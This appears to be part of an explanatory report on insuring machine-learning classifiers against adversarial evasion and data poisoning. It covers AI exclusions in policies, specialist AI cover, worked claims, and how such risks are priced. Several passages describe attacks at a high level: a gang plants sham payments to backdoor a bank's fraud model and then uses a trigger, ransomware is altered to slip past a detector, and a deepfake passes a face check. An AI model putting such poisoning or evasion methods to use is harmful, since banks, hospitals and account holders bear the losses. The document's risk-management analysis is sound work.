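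Cyber insurance is still useful against these attacks, because many end in something it plainly covers, such as ransomware. Fenwick calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, and CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* likewise finds that familiar attacks made worse by AI generally remain within cyber and crime policies. PropertyCasualty360 (2023) reported the reinsurer Swiss Re's view that adversarial attacks might lead to professional indemnity and E&O claims as well as cyber ones.

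### Which AI do the exclusions mean?

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Several insurers have also filed their own, with very different definitions. The table shows how these exclusions might apply to a simple fraud model, such as a logistic regression.

| Exclusion | Where it applies | What it removes | Does it reach a simple fraud model? |
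|---|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI | Probably not |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the wrongs such as defamation | Probably not |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Only injury and property damage | Probably not |
| W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers' (D&O), E&O and fiduciary policies | Claims over the use, deployment or development of AI | Yes, on its wording |
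| Cincinnati Financial | Commercial liability | AI losses, under a definition that starts broadly and ends with generated content | Unclear |
| Frederick Mutual | Commercial liability | Losses from "anything that uses artificial intelligence" | Probably, though the definition is circular |

The ISO forms, as reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), define generative AI as a trained system with the "ability to create content or responses", and give text, images, audio, video and code as examples. An insurer could argue that a detector's answer, "malware", is a response. But that reading would make nearly every trained model generative, so the word "generative" would not meaningfully limit the definition.

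The history of the forms also favours the policyholder. Joseph Lam, who helped write them for ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Gale (*AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, 2025) that AI had been in use for decades and that customers saw particular risks in generative AI. US courts also generally interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer. A classifier's owner has a good case, but getting the insurer to confirm the point in writing would be cheaper than winning it in court.

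The forms don't specify whose AI they apply to. Suppose an intruder uses a deepfake to pass a face check at a factory gate and then injures a guard. The face matcher only compares pictures, but the intruder's software did generate content, so the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. An owner who has checked only its own models would miss this risk.

Berkley's exclusion leaves much less room for argument about the technology. Jones Day (2026) quotes a definition that begins with "any machine-based system". The rest of the definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which a spam filter with two weights does. Gale points out that even a statistical model might fit that part.

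The policy also excludes claims that a policyholder failed to identify content someone else made with AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Detecting such content is a large part of the work of a company that sells identity checks.

The number of policies that contain these exclusions is unknown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed. But approval only allows an insurer to use a form, and in July 2026 Lam told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted ISO's forms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists Philadelphia Insurance among the insurers with their own exclusions, but according to Gale, the company has withdrawn at least one AI exclusion filing.

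Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make a policy hard to sell, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Lam argues, however, that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure a company at all.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes a similar view, and calls exclusions a healthy correction as long as buyers can get the cover back elsewhere. That condition may be hard for a classifier's owner to meet, since much of the replacement cover is for generative AI. No court has issued a leading decision on any of these exclusions. McMullin says most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

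### What the AI products offer

AXA XL's endorsement, which extends its cyber policy, is one of the few that name data poisoning. AXA XL describes the peril as contamination of training data, "not just the client's data". That wording could help a policyholder that trained a model on someone else's poisoned dataset. An ordinary cyber insurer might argue that nobody had touched the policyholder's own systems.

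The product sheet, however, presents the endorsement as cover for businesses that build their own generative AI model. The bank with the poisoned fraud model built its own model, but not a generative one. AXA XL's description of poisoning mentions machine-learning models in general, so the bank should ask whether the endorsement itself is as broad. It should also ask which losses the insurer would pay for, because the description mentions data cleanup and litigation but not money that criminals take when the model approves their payments.

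The definition of a security failure or data breach causes problems in other insurers' policies, but Coalition, a cyber insurer, has widened its own. Coalition (2024) announced an endorsement that added an "AI security event", in which AI caused a failure of a computer system's security. The company has since put AI-specific events into its standard policy, so its customers no longer need the endorsement.

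This is an improvement for some owners. A company whose malware detector passes a malicious file could argue that the detector's error caused the security failure, and that the attacker used AI to write the file. But the coverage, as announced, still requires a security failure. If poisoned data makes a fraud model approve stolen cards while every computer works normally, Coalition's insurer could argue that there was no security failure.

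Armilla, a managing general agent backed by Lloyd's insurers, sells liability cover for "AI model error", according to Leung and colleagues. It launched the product in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The phrase suits a classifier better than most, because a wrong label is plainly a model error. An insurer could still argue that the model worked as designed and that a criminal caused the loss. A supplier should make sure the contract states that it covers errors caused by an attacker.

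Munich Re's aiSure avoids that argument by insuring the model's performance. In the public version, as Leung and colleagues describe it, a supplier guarantees its customers that a model will reach an agreed level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. If the guarantee has no exception for attacks, the customer needs to show only that the model fell short, whether the cause was poisoning or an ordinary change in the data. An owner who built the model in-house has no supplier to guarantee it and would need a different arrangement with Munich Re.

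| Product | Closest match to the two attacks | What a classifier's owner should ask |
|---|---|---|
| AXA XL endorsement | Names data poisoning | Does it apply to a model that generates nothing? |
| Coalition cyber policy | Includes AI events in "security failure" | Does a wrong label count if no computer was breached? |
| Armilla AI liability | Covers model error | Does an error caused by an attacker count? |
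| Munich Re aiSure | Covers a shortfall against a guarantee | Who measures performance, on which inputs, and over what period? |

### Claim one: malware that passes a detector

Suppose criminals alter a ransomware file until a hospital's malware detector classifies it as safe. The file encrypts the hospital's records, and the interruption and repairs cost $3 million.

The hospital should claim on its cyber policy because the criminals entered its systems without permission and demanded a ransom. Coalition's *AI Coverage* gives a nearly identical example, in which AI-generated malware evades detection, and places it under the ordinary insuring clause for ransomware and extortion. The hospital needs the ransom demand, a timeline of the intrusion and records of its costs, but it doesn't need to show how the file evaded the classifier.

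The insurer is more likely to dispute what the hospital told it beforehand. If the hospital said on its application that every computer ran the detector, and the infected one didn't, the insurer may contest the claim. The hospital should keep logs showing that the detector was running and up to date.

After paying, the insurer may try to recover the money from the detector's maker. The maker would turn to its tech E&O policy, and the dispute would probably be over the words "negligent" and "error". Every malware detector misses some files, so one miss proves very little. The claimant needs the file, the product version, its cut-off and its logs, and should also test the unaltered malware on that version. If the detector catches the original but misses the altered copy, the alteration explains the miss.

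Recovery then depends on whether the maker was at fault. A maker that tested for such attacks, kept the results and patched known bypasses has a good defence, but its defence would be poor if the criminals had used a bypass published a year earlier that it never patched. Many software contracts also limit the maker's liability to the fees the customer paid, so the hospital's insurer might recover only a small part of the $3 million.

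General liability insurance probably won't pay for the records, because standard US forms don't treat electronic data as physical property. It becomes relevant if a patient is injured while the systems are down and sues the hospital or the maker. If the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer might look for evidence that the criminals wrote the malware with a language model. It would then have to connect the use of the model to the patient's injury, and that connection is remote even for wording as broad as "arising out of".

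The maker might also have AI cover. A policy for model error could pay for the maker's legal defence if the insurer accepts that a successful attack is an error. Cover for a performance guarantee is less likely to help. If the maker guaranteed that the product would detect 95% of malware each month, one missed file wouldn't breach the guarantee, however much damage it did.

### Claim two: a poisoned fraud model

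The gang in the earlier example made 300 sham payments, waited for the bank to retrain its fraud model, and then used stolen cards with the backdoor trigger. Suppose it made 1,000 stolen-card payments of $300 each before the bank noticed.

The bank's cyber insurer would probably argue that nobody broke in, because the gang had accounts and used the payment service normally. The bank could answer that it never validly authorized the access, because the accounts were fraudulent. Even if that argument succeeds, the bank has to show that the insuring clause covers stolen money as well as the cost of investigating and repairing its systems.

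A crime policy looks more natural, since this was theft. But many crime policies cover only "direct" losses, and several steps separate the sham payments from the stolen ones. The bank should base its claim on the stolen-card payments, each of which cost it money immediately, and present the poisoning as the reason its controls failed. An insurer may also object that social engineering cover, which pays when a trick leads someone to send money, often applies to deceived employees, whereas here the criminals deceived a model. A computer fraud clause would fit better, if the policy has one and it doesn't exclude card losses.

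Tech E&O doesn't cover the bank's own losses on its own model. It applies if a supplier built the model or an outside firm labelled the data, because the bank could then sue that company. General liability is unlikely to cover anyone, since there was no injury or physical damage.

The bank's evidence has to separate the effect of the poison from ordinary fraud. It should retrain the model on the same data without the gang's payments and run the 1,000 stolen-card payments through both versions. Using the figures from the earlier section on poisoning tests, a clean model would decline 950 of them, and the poisoned model approved 665 of those 950. The loss due to poisoning is therefore

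665 × $300 = $199,500

A clean model would also have approved anything else that the poisoned model approved. The bank should train several clean models and report the range. All of this requires the old data, the training settings and the model in use at the time. A bank that deletes its models every week may be able to prove a loss but not its cause.

With a performance guarantee the bank could skip much of that work, but it might get nothing. American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* describes a fraud model that catches only 80% of fraudulent transactions in a month, leaving its users with twice the fraud they expected. That implies they expected it to catch 90%. Now suppose criminals make 10,000 other fraudulent payments in the month of the attack, and the bank's model catches 9,000 of them. Even if it misses all 1,000 of the gang's payments, its overall rate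 is

9,000 / 11,000 = 81.8%

A guarantee of 85% would pay, while one of 80% would not. If the gang had made only 300 payments, the rate would have been 87.4%, and neither would have paid. A backdoor that lowers the average only a little can therefore fail to trigger a guarantee that works well against a general decline.

The bank and its insurer might also disagree about which year's policy applies if the gang planted its sham payments in November, the insurer added an AI exclusion in January, and the gang started using stolen cards in February. Many cyber and crime policies go by the date when the policyholder discovered the loss, which would favour the insurer here.

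### Claim three: a face match fooled by a deepfake

Suppose a criminal makes a deepfake of a bank customer, feeds it to the bank's app in place of the camera picture, and passes the face check. He transfers $80,000 out of the customer's account, and the bank refunds her.

The cyber claim is stronger here than it would be for a new account opened in her name. The criminal entered her existing account, so the bank can say he gained unauthorized access to her money and data. For a new account, the insurer could reply that the bank itself decided to open it. In both cases, the insurer may also argue, along the lines Kennedys describes, that the network worked correctly and accepted a fake.

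Coalition covers transfers that result from deepfake instructions, but in its published example an employee wires money after a video call with a fake finance director. In the bank's case, no employee saw the video. The bank should ask whether an "instruction" can go to an automated system, and ask its crime insurer the same question. Leung and colleagues note a related dispute in crime insurance over whether AI-generated content is a "direct" communication.

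The word "deepfake" in a product's name can mislead. Coalition's separate deepfake endorsement deals with harm to reputation. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* lists the endorsement's services as forensic analysis, legal help with removing the fake, and crisis communications. These may help the bank, but they wouldn't replace the $80,000.

If another company supplied the face check, the bank may claim against that supplier, which would turn to its tech E&O policy. Berkley's exclusion would be a serious obstacle, both because the product is AI and because the claim is that it failed to recognise a fake. A policy for model error might not cover the loss if it lists only the face matcher as the insured model. As in the Shanghai tax fraud, the matcher may have been right and the mistake may lie in the software around it.

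General liability insurance is unlikely to respond. The customer might sue over the use of her face, and lawyers could argue that this falls under the policy's cover for defamation and some invasions of privacy. If CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 is attached, the insurer would have a strong defence, because a deepfake is generative AI by any definition.

The bank therefore needs evidence of how the criminal did it. Proof of a deepfake supports a claim under Coalition's transfer cover but could trigger a generative AI exclusion in another policy. Proof of a replayed recording or a wig would weaken the Coalition claim but help the bank avoid the exclusion. The bank should keep the original video, the match and liveness scores, the software versions, and any signs that the picture didn't come from the phone's camera. Many identity checks delete the video quickly for privacy reasons, so the bank should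 agree with the insurer beforehand on what it may keep and for how long.

### Changing the wording before a loss

Fenwick suggests that policyholders negotiate endorsements written for their own circumstances. For a classifier's owner, a few additions would settle most of the disputes above:

- A security failure includes a wrong result from a security classifier after somebody altered its input, even without unauthorized access.
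- Data poisoning includes false labels and feedback, and applies to data from outside the company and to models of every kind.
- An instruction to transfer money may go to an automated system as well as an employee.
- An exclusion for generative AI doesn't apply merely because a criminal used it.

An insurer may refuse cover or charge more than it is worth. A refusal is still useful because the owner learns of the gap while there is time to look elsewhere. The owner should put the same questions to all its insurers together. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in each kind of policy, so a company can hold four kinds and find that each leaves out the same loss. The limiting wording may be in a definition or an application form rather than in an exclusion labelled "AI".

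A large company can also fill gaps through a captive, an insurer it owns. Fenwick describes a captive policy that would pay for losses other policies leave uncovered because of an AI exclusion or a low limit. The company decides what the captive covers, so it can include evasion and poisoning by name without an outside insurer's agreement. But unless the captive buys reinsurance, the company is still covering losses with its own money, and one large loss could use up years of premiums.

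## How to estimate and price the loss

An insurer that covers evasion or poisoning attacks has to price that cover, and so does a company that uses its own captive insurer. Both start with the expected annual loss, which is the expected number of losses a year multiplied by their average size. Nobody has good figures for either type of attack, so insurers have to work from incident counts, test results and a good deal of judgement.

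### What incident counts can show

In *Coverage Without Casualties?* (June 2026), a companion to their comparison of threats and policies, Leung and colleagues matched the same 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. The number of products that claimed to cover a threat was only weakly related to how often the threat appeared. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, the loss of accuracy as real-world data changes, although it had no recorded incidents. Only three claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril.

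Their main paper repeats these two counts but gives none for evasion or poisoning. A count for evasion would be hard to interpret because that row of the matrix also includes getting past identity checks. An incident like the Shanghai tax fraud could count as either evasion or deepfake fraud. The zero for drift is probably too low, since a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and held 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns that incident databases rely on media coverage. They therefore miss unreported incidents and include too many from large, English-speaking companies.

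Some collections also include attacks that harmed nobody. *genai incidents*, an open dataset, includes disclosed vulnerabilities, red-team findings and research demonstrations as well as real attacks, provided each has a public link. An insurer that counted every entry as a loss would base its premiums partly on events that cost nothing.

Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports the broker WTW's estimate that AI incidents of all kinds rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But companies used much more AI in those years, so the risk to any one of them may not have risen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares incidents with usage to allow for this, but only for the most advanced general-purpose models.

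The available loss totals don't isolate data poisoning and evasion. The FBI logged $893 million in reported US fraud losses involving AI in one year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* That total covers fraud that AI made possible, including the deception of people as well as classifiers. A claim rate taken from ordinary cybercrime would be no better as a basis for pricing. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorts 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents into kinds of loss, but declines to estimate claim rates for AI agents from them.

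Claims records would be the best evidence, but Leung and colleagues found no AI insurance product with a published record of how its claims developed over time. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has a longer history but doesn't publish losses for its AI cover.

### Are the attacks too rare to matter?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't immediately need robust models because the attacks are improbable. For an average company, they rate the probability of poisoning as nearly zero, however much the attacker knows. They rate white-box evasion as also nearly zero, black-box evasion as low and gray-box evasion as medium. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and aren't derived from attack counts.

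Raff and colleagues give several reasons. Attackers usually have easier options. Someone able to alter a medical scan undetected could probably change the patient's record instead, and malware authors can use ready-made tools that disguise a file's contents. Attackers with incomplete knowledge also fail more often. In one experiment they cite, such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full access. To counter poisoning, they recommend signing data and labels, and returning to an older dataset if something goes wrong.

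The phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues supports part of this, since its attackers relied on simple methods. But an insurer pays the same for a break-in whether the attacker used an optimiser or a simple method. The study found that 2.2% of the pages the detector had marked as uncertain were evasive. This is one of the few attack rates with a known denominator, but it covers only those uncertain pages, so the study is poor evidence that evasion is rare.

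Raff and colleagues also calculate when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. Ignoring training costs, the two models are equally good when

cₐ × p × (A − z) = cₙ × (1 − p) × z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacked inputs, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes on the other inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = p × A. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model saves money only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison lost 7.9 points on average, far more than this limit.

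However, the answer depends heavily on the two costs. With the same 7.9-point loss and 1% attack rate, the robust model breaks even if an error caused by an attacker costs nine times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio is plausible for a bank. Raff and colleagues point out that an honest customer may return a loan approved by mistake, whereas a criminal sends the money abroad, and that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude.

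They greatly overstate the benefit of a robust model by assuming that it defeats every attack. But they also overstate its training cost, which they put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual, whereas ten-step adversarial training takes about nine times as long as standard training.

Raff and colleagues' argument also depends on the effort an attack takes, which is falling because AI agents can now break some published defences for a few dollars an attempt. The researchers themselves expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest route for attackers eventually, as companies close the others.

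They also make exceptions for governments, banks, companies that supply models to others, and makers of products that attackers can take apart at home, such as antivirus software. These owners have the most reason to ask for cover, so an insurer that priced a policy using the average company's risk would probably charge its actual clients too little.

### Attacks that nobody counts

The main reply to the argument that attacks are improbable is that successful attacks can go unnoticed. People who have never heard of an evasion attack are unlikely to report one, and Raff and colleagues cite two studies for the view that most practitioners don't know the subject. They also cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

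Victims may also notice a loss without recognising its cause. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* predicts that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice. If a thief alters a payment to get it past a fraud model, the bank will most likely record the loss as card fraud.

If victims noticed half of all successful attacks, traced 10% of those to an altered input, and published 4% of the cases they traced, the public record would contain one successful attack in 500. These percentages are invented, but they show why a short list of published incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

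A record with no incidents is also weaker evidence of a low attack rate if companies fail to recognise some attacks. If 100 insured companies go five years without reporting an attack, an insurer can be 95% confident that the yearly rate per company is below 0.6%, provided the companies would have reported every attack. If they would have recognised only one in ten, the limit rises to about 6%.

An insurer still can't assume any rate it likes. Policies pay for losses that somebody notices, and a bank's existing fraud claims already include money lost through evasion, though they record it as fraud without identifying the cause. An insurer needs to know the cause to price a policy that covers poisoning but not ordinary fraud, or to decide which safeguards deserve a discount.

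Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions to set an upper limit on the share that are attacks. If a bank carefully checks 3,000 approved payments and finds no attack, it can be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%. Among 2 million payments, up to 2,000 could still be fraudulent, worth $600,000 at $300 each.

### Six tests of insurability

Insurers judge new risks by criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Leung and colleagues reduce these to six and place data poisoning and evasion in their most insurable tier, where a risk should substantially meet all six. However, they score only three of that tier's perils individually, and neither attack is among them. The attacks look less insurable when each criterion is applied separately.

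| Criterion | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Mostly met: the attack is deliberate, but the client can't predict it | Doubtful: the poison may already be in the model when the policy starts |
| Assessability | Partly met: tests measure success but not the number of attempts | Weak: each test needs many retrainings, and confirmed cases are scarce |
| Independence | Depends on how many clients use the same product | Depends on shared datasets, base models and suppliers |
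| Bounded loss | Met for a fraud model with payment limits, but harder for a malware detector | Depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed |
| Affordable premium | Possible if losses are independent | Possible for a small limit, but hard to verify |
| No intent by the insured | Usually met | Usually met, though an employee may be the poisoner |

The first row is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Insurers cover burglary, which is also deliberate, because the householder doesn't choose the date. Poisoning differs in that the damage can occur months before the loss. An insurer could exclude models trained before a certain date, but that would remove much of the cover a new client wants.

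Leung and colleagues treat the maximum loss as bounded because contracts and policies have limits. That holds for any policy with a limit, however dangerous the risk, so it doesn't show that these attacks are especially insurable. They also infer that pricing is feasible because several insurers offer cover, but their evidence for that cover is the same marketing material they used for their matrix.

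Their six criteria don't separately list information asymmetry, where the client knows more about the risk than the insurer does. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, list it among the three worst obstacles to insuring generative AI, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls it the most fundamental. CSIS notes that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the controls they claim to have exist.

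Suppose half of an insurer's clients have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million and the other half have a 3% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $20,000 a year. The safer clients, whose expected loss is only $10,000, may then leave, which would raise the minimum price for the rest to $30,000. Jia and colleagues found hints of this problem, called adverse selection, in a survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions. Businesses that used generative AI heavily, or had suffered serious failures, were keener to buy cover.

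Jia and colleagues consider traditional AI, including classifiers, relatively insurable because a model with one narrow task fails more predictably. That is reasonable for ordinary errors but less convincing when an attacker is looking for failures nobody predicted.

### When many clients fail together

Leung and colleagues describe losses in the most insurable tier as often independent across deployments. They treat the failure of a widely used base model as a separate peril and conclude that losses from it are not independent. This split makes poisoning look more independent than it is, because a backdoor in a popular base model is both a poisoning attack and a base-model failure.

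Different companies' classifiers often have much in common. Raff and colleagues describe networks pretrained on ImageNet as ubiquitous starting points for image systems, which makes the systems' details easier to guess. Companies also download the same datasets and buy from the same suppliers, and adversarial examples often transfer between models. CyberCube lists single points of failure among the traits AI risk shares with cyber risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. That figure mostly concerns language models and may not hold for fraud or malware detection.

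Clients that share a weakness may not all suffer a loss, because the attacker still has to reach each one. This is easy with malware, since criminals can send the same altered file to thousands of companies, but much harder for a thief who needs fresh stolen cards at every bank. A poisoned dataset reaches everyone who trains on it, but the backdoor may not work in all their models. A patch also limits the damage if clients install it before the attack spreads.

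The effect on an insurer can still be severe. Take 100 clients, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 million. The expected total is $2 million a year whether or not the losses are related. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from that average, is very different:

Independent losses: √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) × $1 million = $1.4 million

All clients fail together: 100 × √(0.02 × 0.98) × $1 million = $14 million

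In the second case, the insurer pays nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $100 million in each of the other two. It must hold enough money to cover a bad year, and investors expect a return on that money. The table assumes that this return is 8% a year and that the insurer must be able to pay every claim in 99 years out of 100. It leaves out staff and other expenses.

| Clients that fail together | Standard deviation | Money the insurer must hold | Premium per client |
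|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4 million | $6 million | $24,800 |
| 40 that use one supplier | $5.7 million | $41 million | $52,800 |
| All 100 | $14 million | $100 million | $100,000 |

Each client's own risk is the same in every row, with an expected loss of $20,000. The rest of the premium covers the possibility of shared failure. A client willing to pay $24,800 might well refuse to pay $100,000, so a lack of independence between clients' losses can also make the premium unaffordable.

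Signing more clients helps only if their losses are independent. With 1,000 independent clients, the standard deviation falls from 70% of the expected loss to 22%. If 40% of them share one supplier, it falls only from 285% to 281%. The insurer would do better to ask each client for its list of datasets, base models and suppliers, and stop adding clients who depend on the same one.

### From a test score to a premium

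Robust accuracy is not a probability of loss, because it assumes that somebody attacks every input. For an evasion policy, the insurer needs something closer to this:

expected yearly loss = attempts × share that succeed × share that later checks miss × average loss

Suppose thieves try 2,000 altered payments a year against a bank. The fraud model passes 30% of them, later checks miss 60% of those, and each costs $300. The expected loss is

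2,000 × 0.30 × 0.60 × $300 = $108,000

The robustness test supplies only the 30% figure. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 200 to 20,000, the expected loss ranges from $10,800 to $1.08 million, and a more precise test wouldn't narrow that range.

When attackers can retry, losses fall proportionally less than the success rate of a single attempt. Suppose the bank cuts that rate from 30% to 15%. A thief who can make ten independent attempts at each theft would then succeed 80% of the time, down from 97%, so losses would fall by about a sixth rather than half. An insurer might therefore give a larger discount for a limit on attempts than for a better robustness score.

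Poisoning needs a different calculation, because one successful attack can cause hundreds of losses. In the earlier examples, 300 sham payments planted a working backdoor in eight runs out of ten, and the gang then stole $199,500. If the bank has a 5% chance of facing such a gang in a given year, the expected loss is

0.05 × 0.8 × $199,500 = $7,980

The 5% is a guess, but the test shows the insurer that finding the backdoor in half the time would roughly halve the loss.

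A formula for ordinary classifier errors already exists. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, work out the premium for a model that diagnoses Covid-19. The insurer must charge at least

D × (false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + miss rate × cost of a miss + uncertainty loading)

where D is the number of patients. They put the cost of a false alarm at $216, for five days of less productive work at home. A miss comes to $4,684 on their figures, mostly because the patient infects other people. With 100 patients, both error rates at 10% and their higher level of uncertainty, the minimum premium is

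100 × ($21.60 + $468.40 + $2,000) = $249,000

About 80% of that is the loading for uncertainty about the system. Ge and Zhu expect this loading to shrink as people learn more about AI. They leave adversarial attacks to future work, where the uncertainty might shrink less reliably because attackers learn too. To cover attacks, their model would also need a separate miss rate for attacked inputs.

Ge and Zhu would refuse to insure a diagnostic model whose accuracy, averaged over infected and healthy patients, is 80% or less. An insurer could set a similar floor for a classifier's robustness, but it would also have to specify the threat model, or clients would choose an easy test.

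Insurers don't want to cover the whole loss because the policyholder would then have less reason to prevent it. Suppose extra poisoning tests cost a bank $50,000 a year and cut its expected losses by $100,000. With full cover, the insurer gets the benefit, so the bank has no financial reason to run the tests unless its premium falls. If the premium stays the same, the bank gains only if it bears more than half of each loss itself. Alternatively, the insurer can make the tests a condition of cover.

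### Terms that make up for a missing price

Insurers can't calculate the premium with much confidence, so they limit what they could lose. Jia and colleagues report that additions to existing policies often come with sublimits, which cap the payment for one kind of loss. With a $250,000 sublimit for poisoning, the worst year in the example above would cost the insurer $25 million instead of $100 million. Each client would have to cover the other $750,000 itself.

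Insurers can exclude the shared failures from cover altogether. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises them to exclude risks that they can't yet insure, such as losses from the failure of an outside company's base model. That would protect the insurer from the losses in the bottom row of the premium table, but it could also remove cover for a backdoored download, one of the poisoning cases an owner can do least about.

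Other terms give the insurer information. Jia and colleagues suggest that policies require model audits, outside certification, restrictions on use and regular reports. Munich Re's performance cover works partly this way, according to Leung and colleagues. The premium rises with the volume of use, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports let the insurer spot a group of failing models early.

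*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using test scores instead of claims history to set prices, with discounts for particular safeguards. Insurers could check whether the scores predict losses by recording every client's score when the policy starts and comparing it with later claims. If clients with high scores have as many losses as clients with low scores, the scores don't justify a discount.

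Insurers can also require a technical report before they settle a large claim, because without one they may pay a valid claim and learn nothing about its cause. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes a method for deciding whether a client's records can link the state of an AI system to an insured loss. The method is for AI agents, but it covers a supplier's compromised model running inside the client's system. For a classifier, the report could draw on the same records that the owner needs to prove a claim.

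### Where better loss data could come from

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes several ways to collect data on AI incidents, most modelled on schemes in other industries. Leung and colleagues add a data call, in which a regulator orders insurers to supply their claims experience.

| Proposal | Model for it | What it would add | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database shared by insurers | CyberAcuView, for cyber insurance | Amounts paid, and the number of clients with no claim | Uninsured losses |
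| Compulsory disclosure of severe incidents | SEC rules on cyber incidents | Large losses that companies would rather hide | Small losses, and attacks nobody recognised |
| Anonymous voluntary reports to NIST | NASA's reporting system for aviation safety | Near misses, such as an evasion that a second check caught | The rate, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent |
| A centre where companies share warnings about AI threats | Similar centres for cyberattacks | Early notice of an attack that is spreading | Probably the cost |
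| A regulator's data call | None named | Claims from the whole market | The technical cause, unless the form asks for it |

*Whose Risks Count?* had to leave out companies that don't file with the SEC, although OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Even for companies that do file, the study couldn't tell whether an incident missing from the filings had cost nothing or had a cost the company didn't disclose. A useful disclosure rule would therefore require companies to state an incident's cost, even if it is zero.

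The shared insurers' database looks best for pricing because it would cover clients with and without losses. It should record the ATLAS technique and version, whether the attempt succeeded, the results of the client's last test, and the datasets and base models involved. Recording the datasets and base models would let insurers see shared failures that look like unrelated claims in each company's own files. Anonymous reports would be more useful to people who build defences.

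*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that loss data on the most advanced AI goes out of date quickly. A fraud model's task changes more slowly, so its claims history should stay useful longer, at least until attackers get better tools.

Pooling also saves time. To estimate a 2% yearly loss rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, insurers need about 3,000 client-years of records. One insurer with 100 clients would need 30 years to collect them, while ten such insurers could do it together in three. It will take longer if some of those clients depend on the same supplier, because their losses are not independent.
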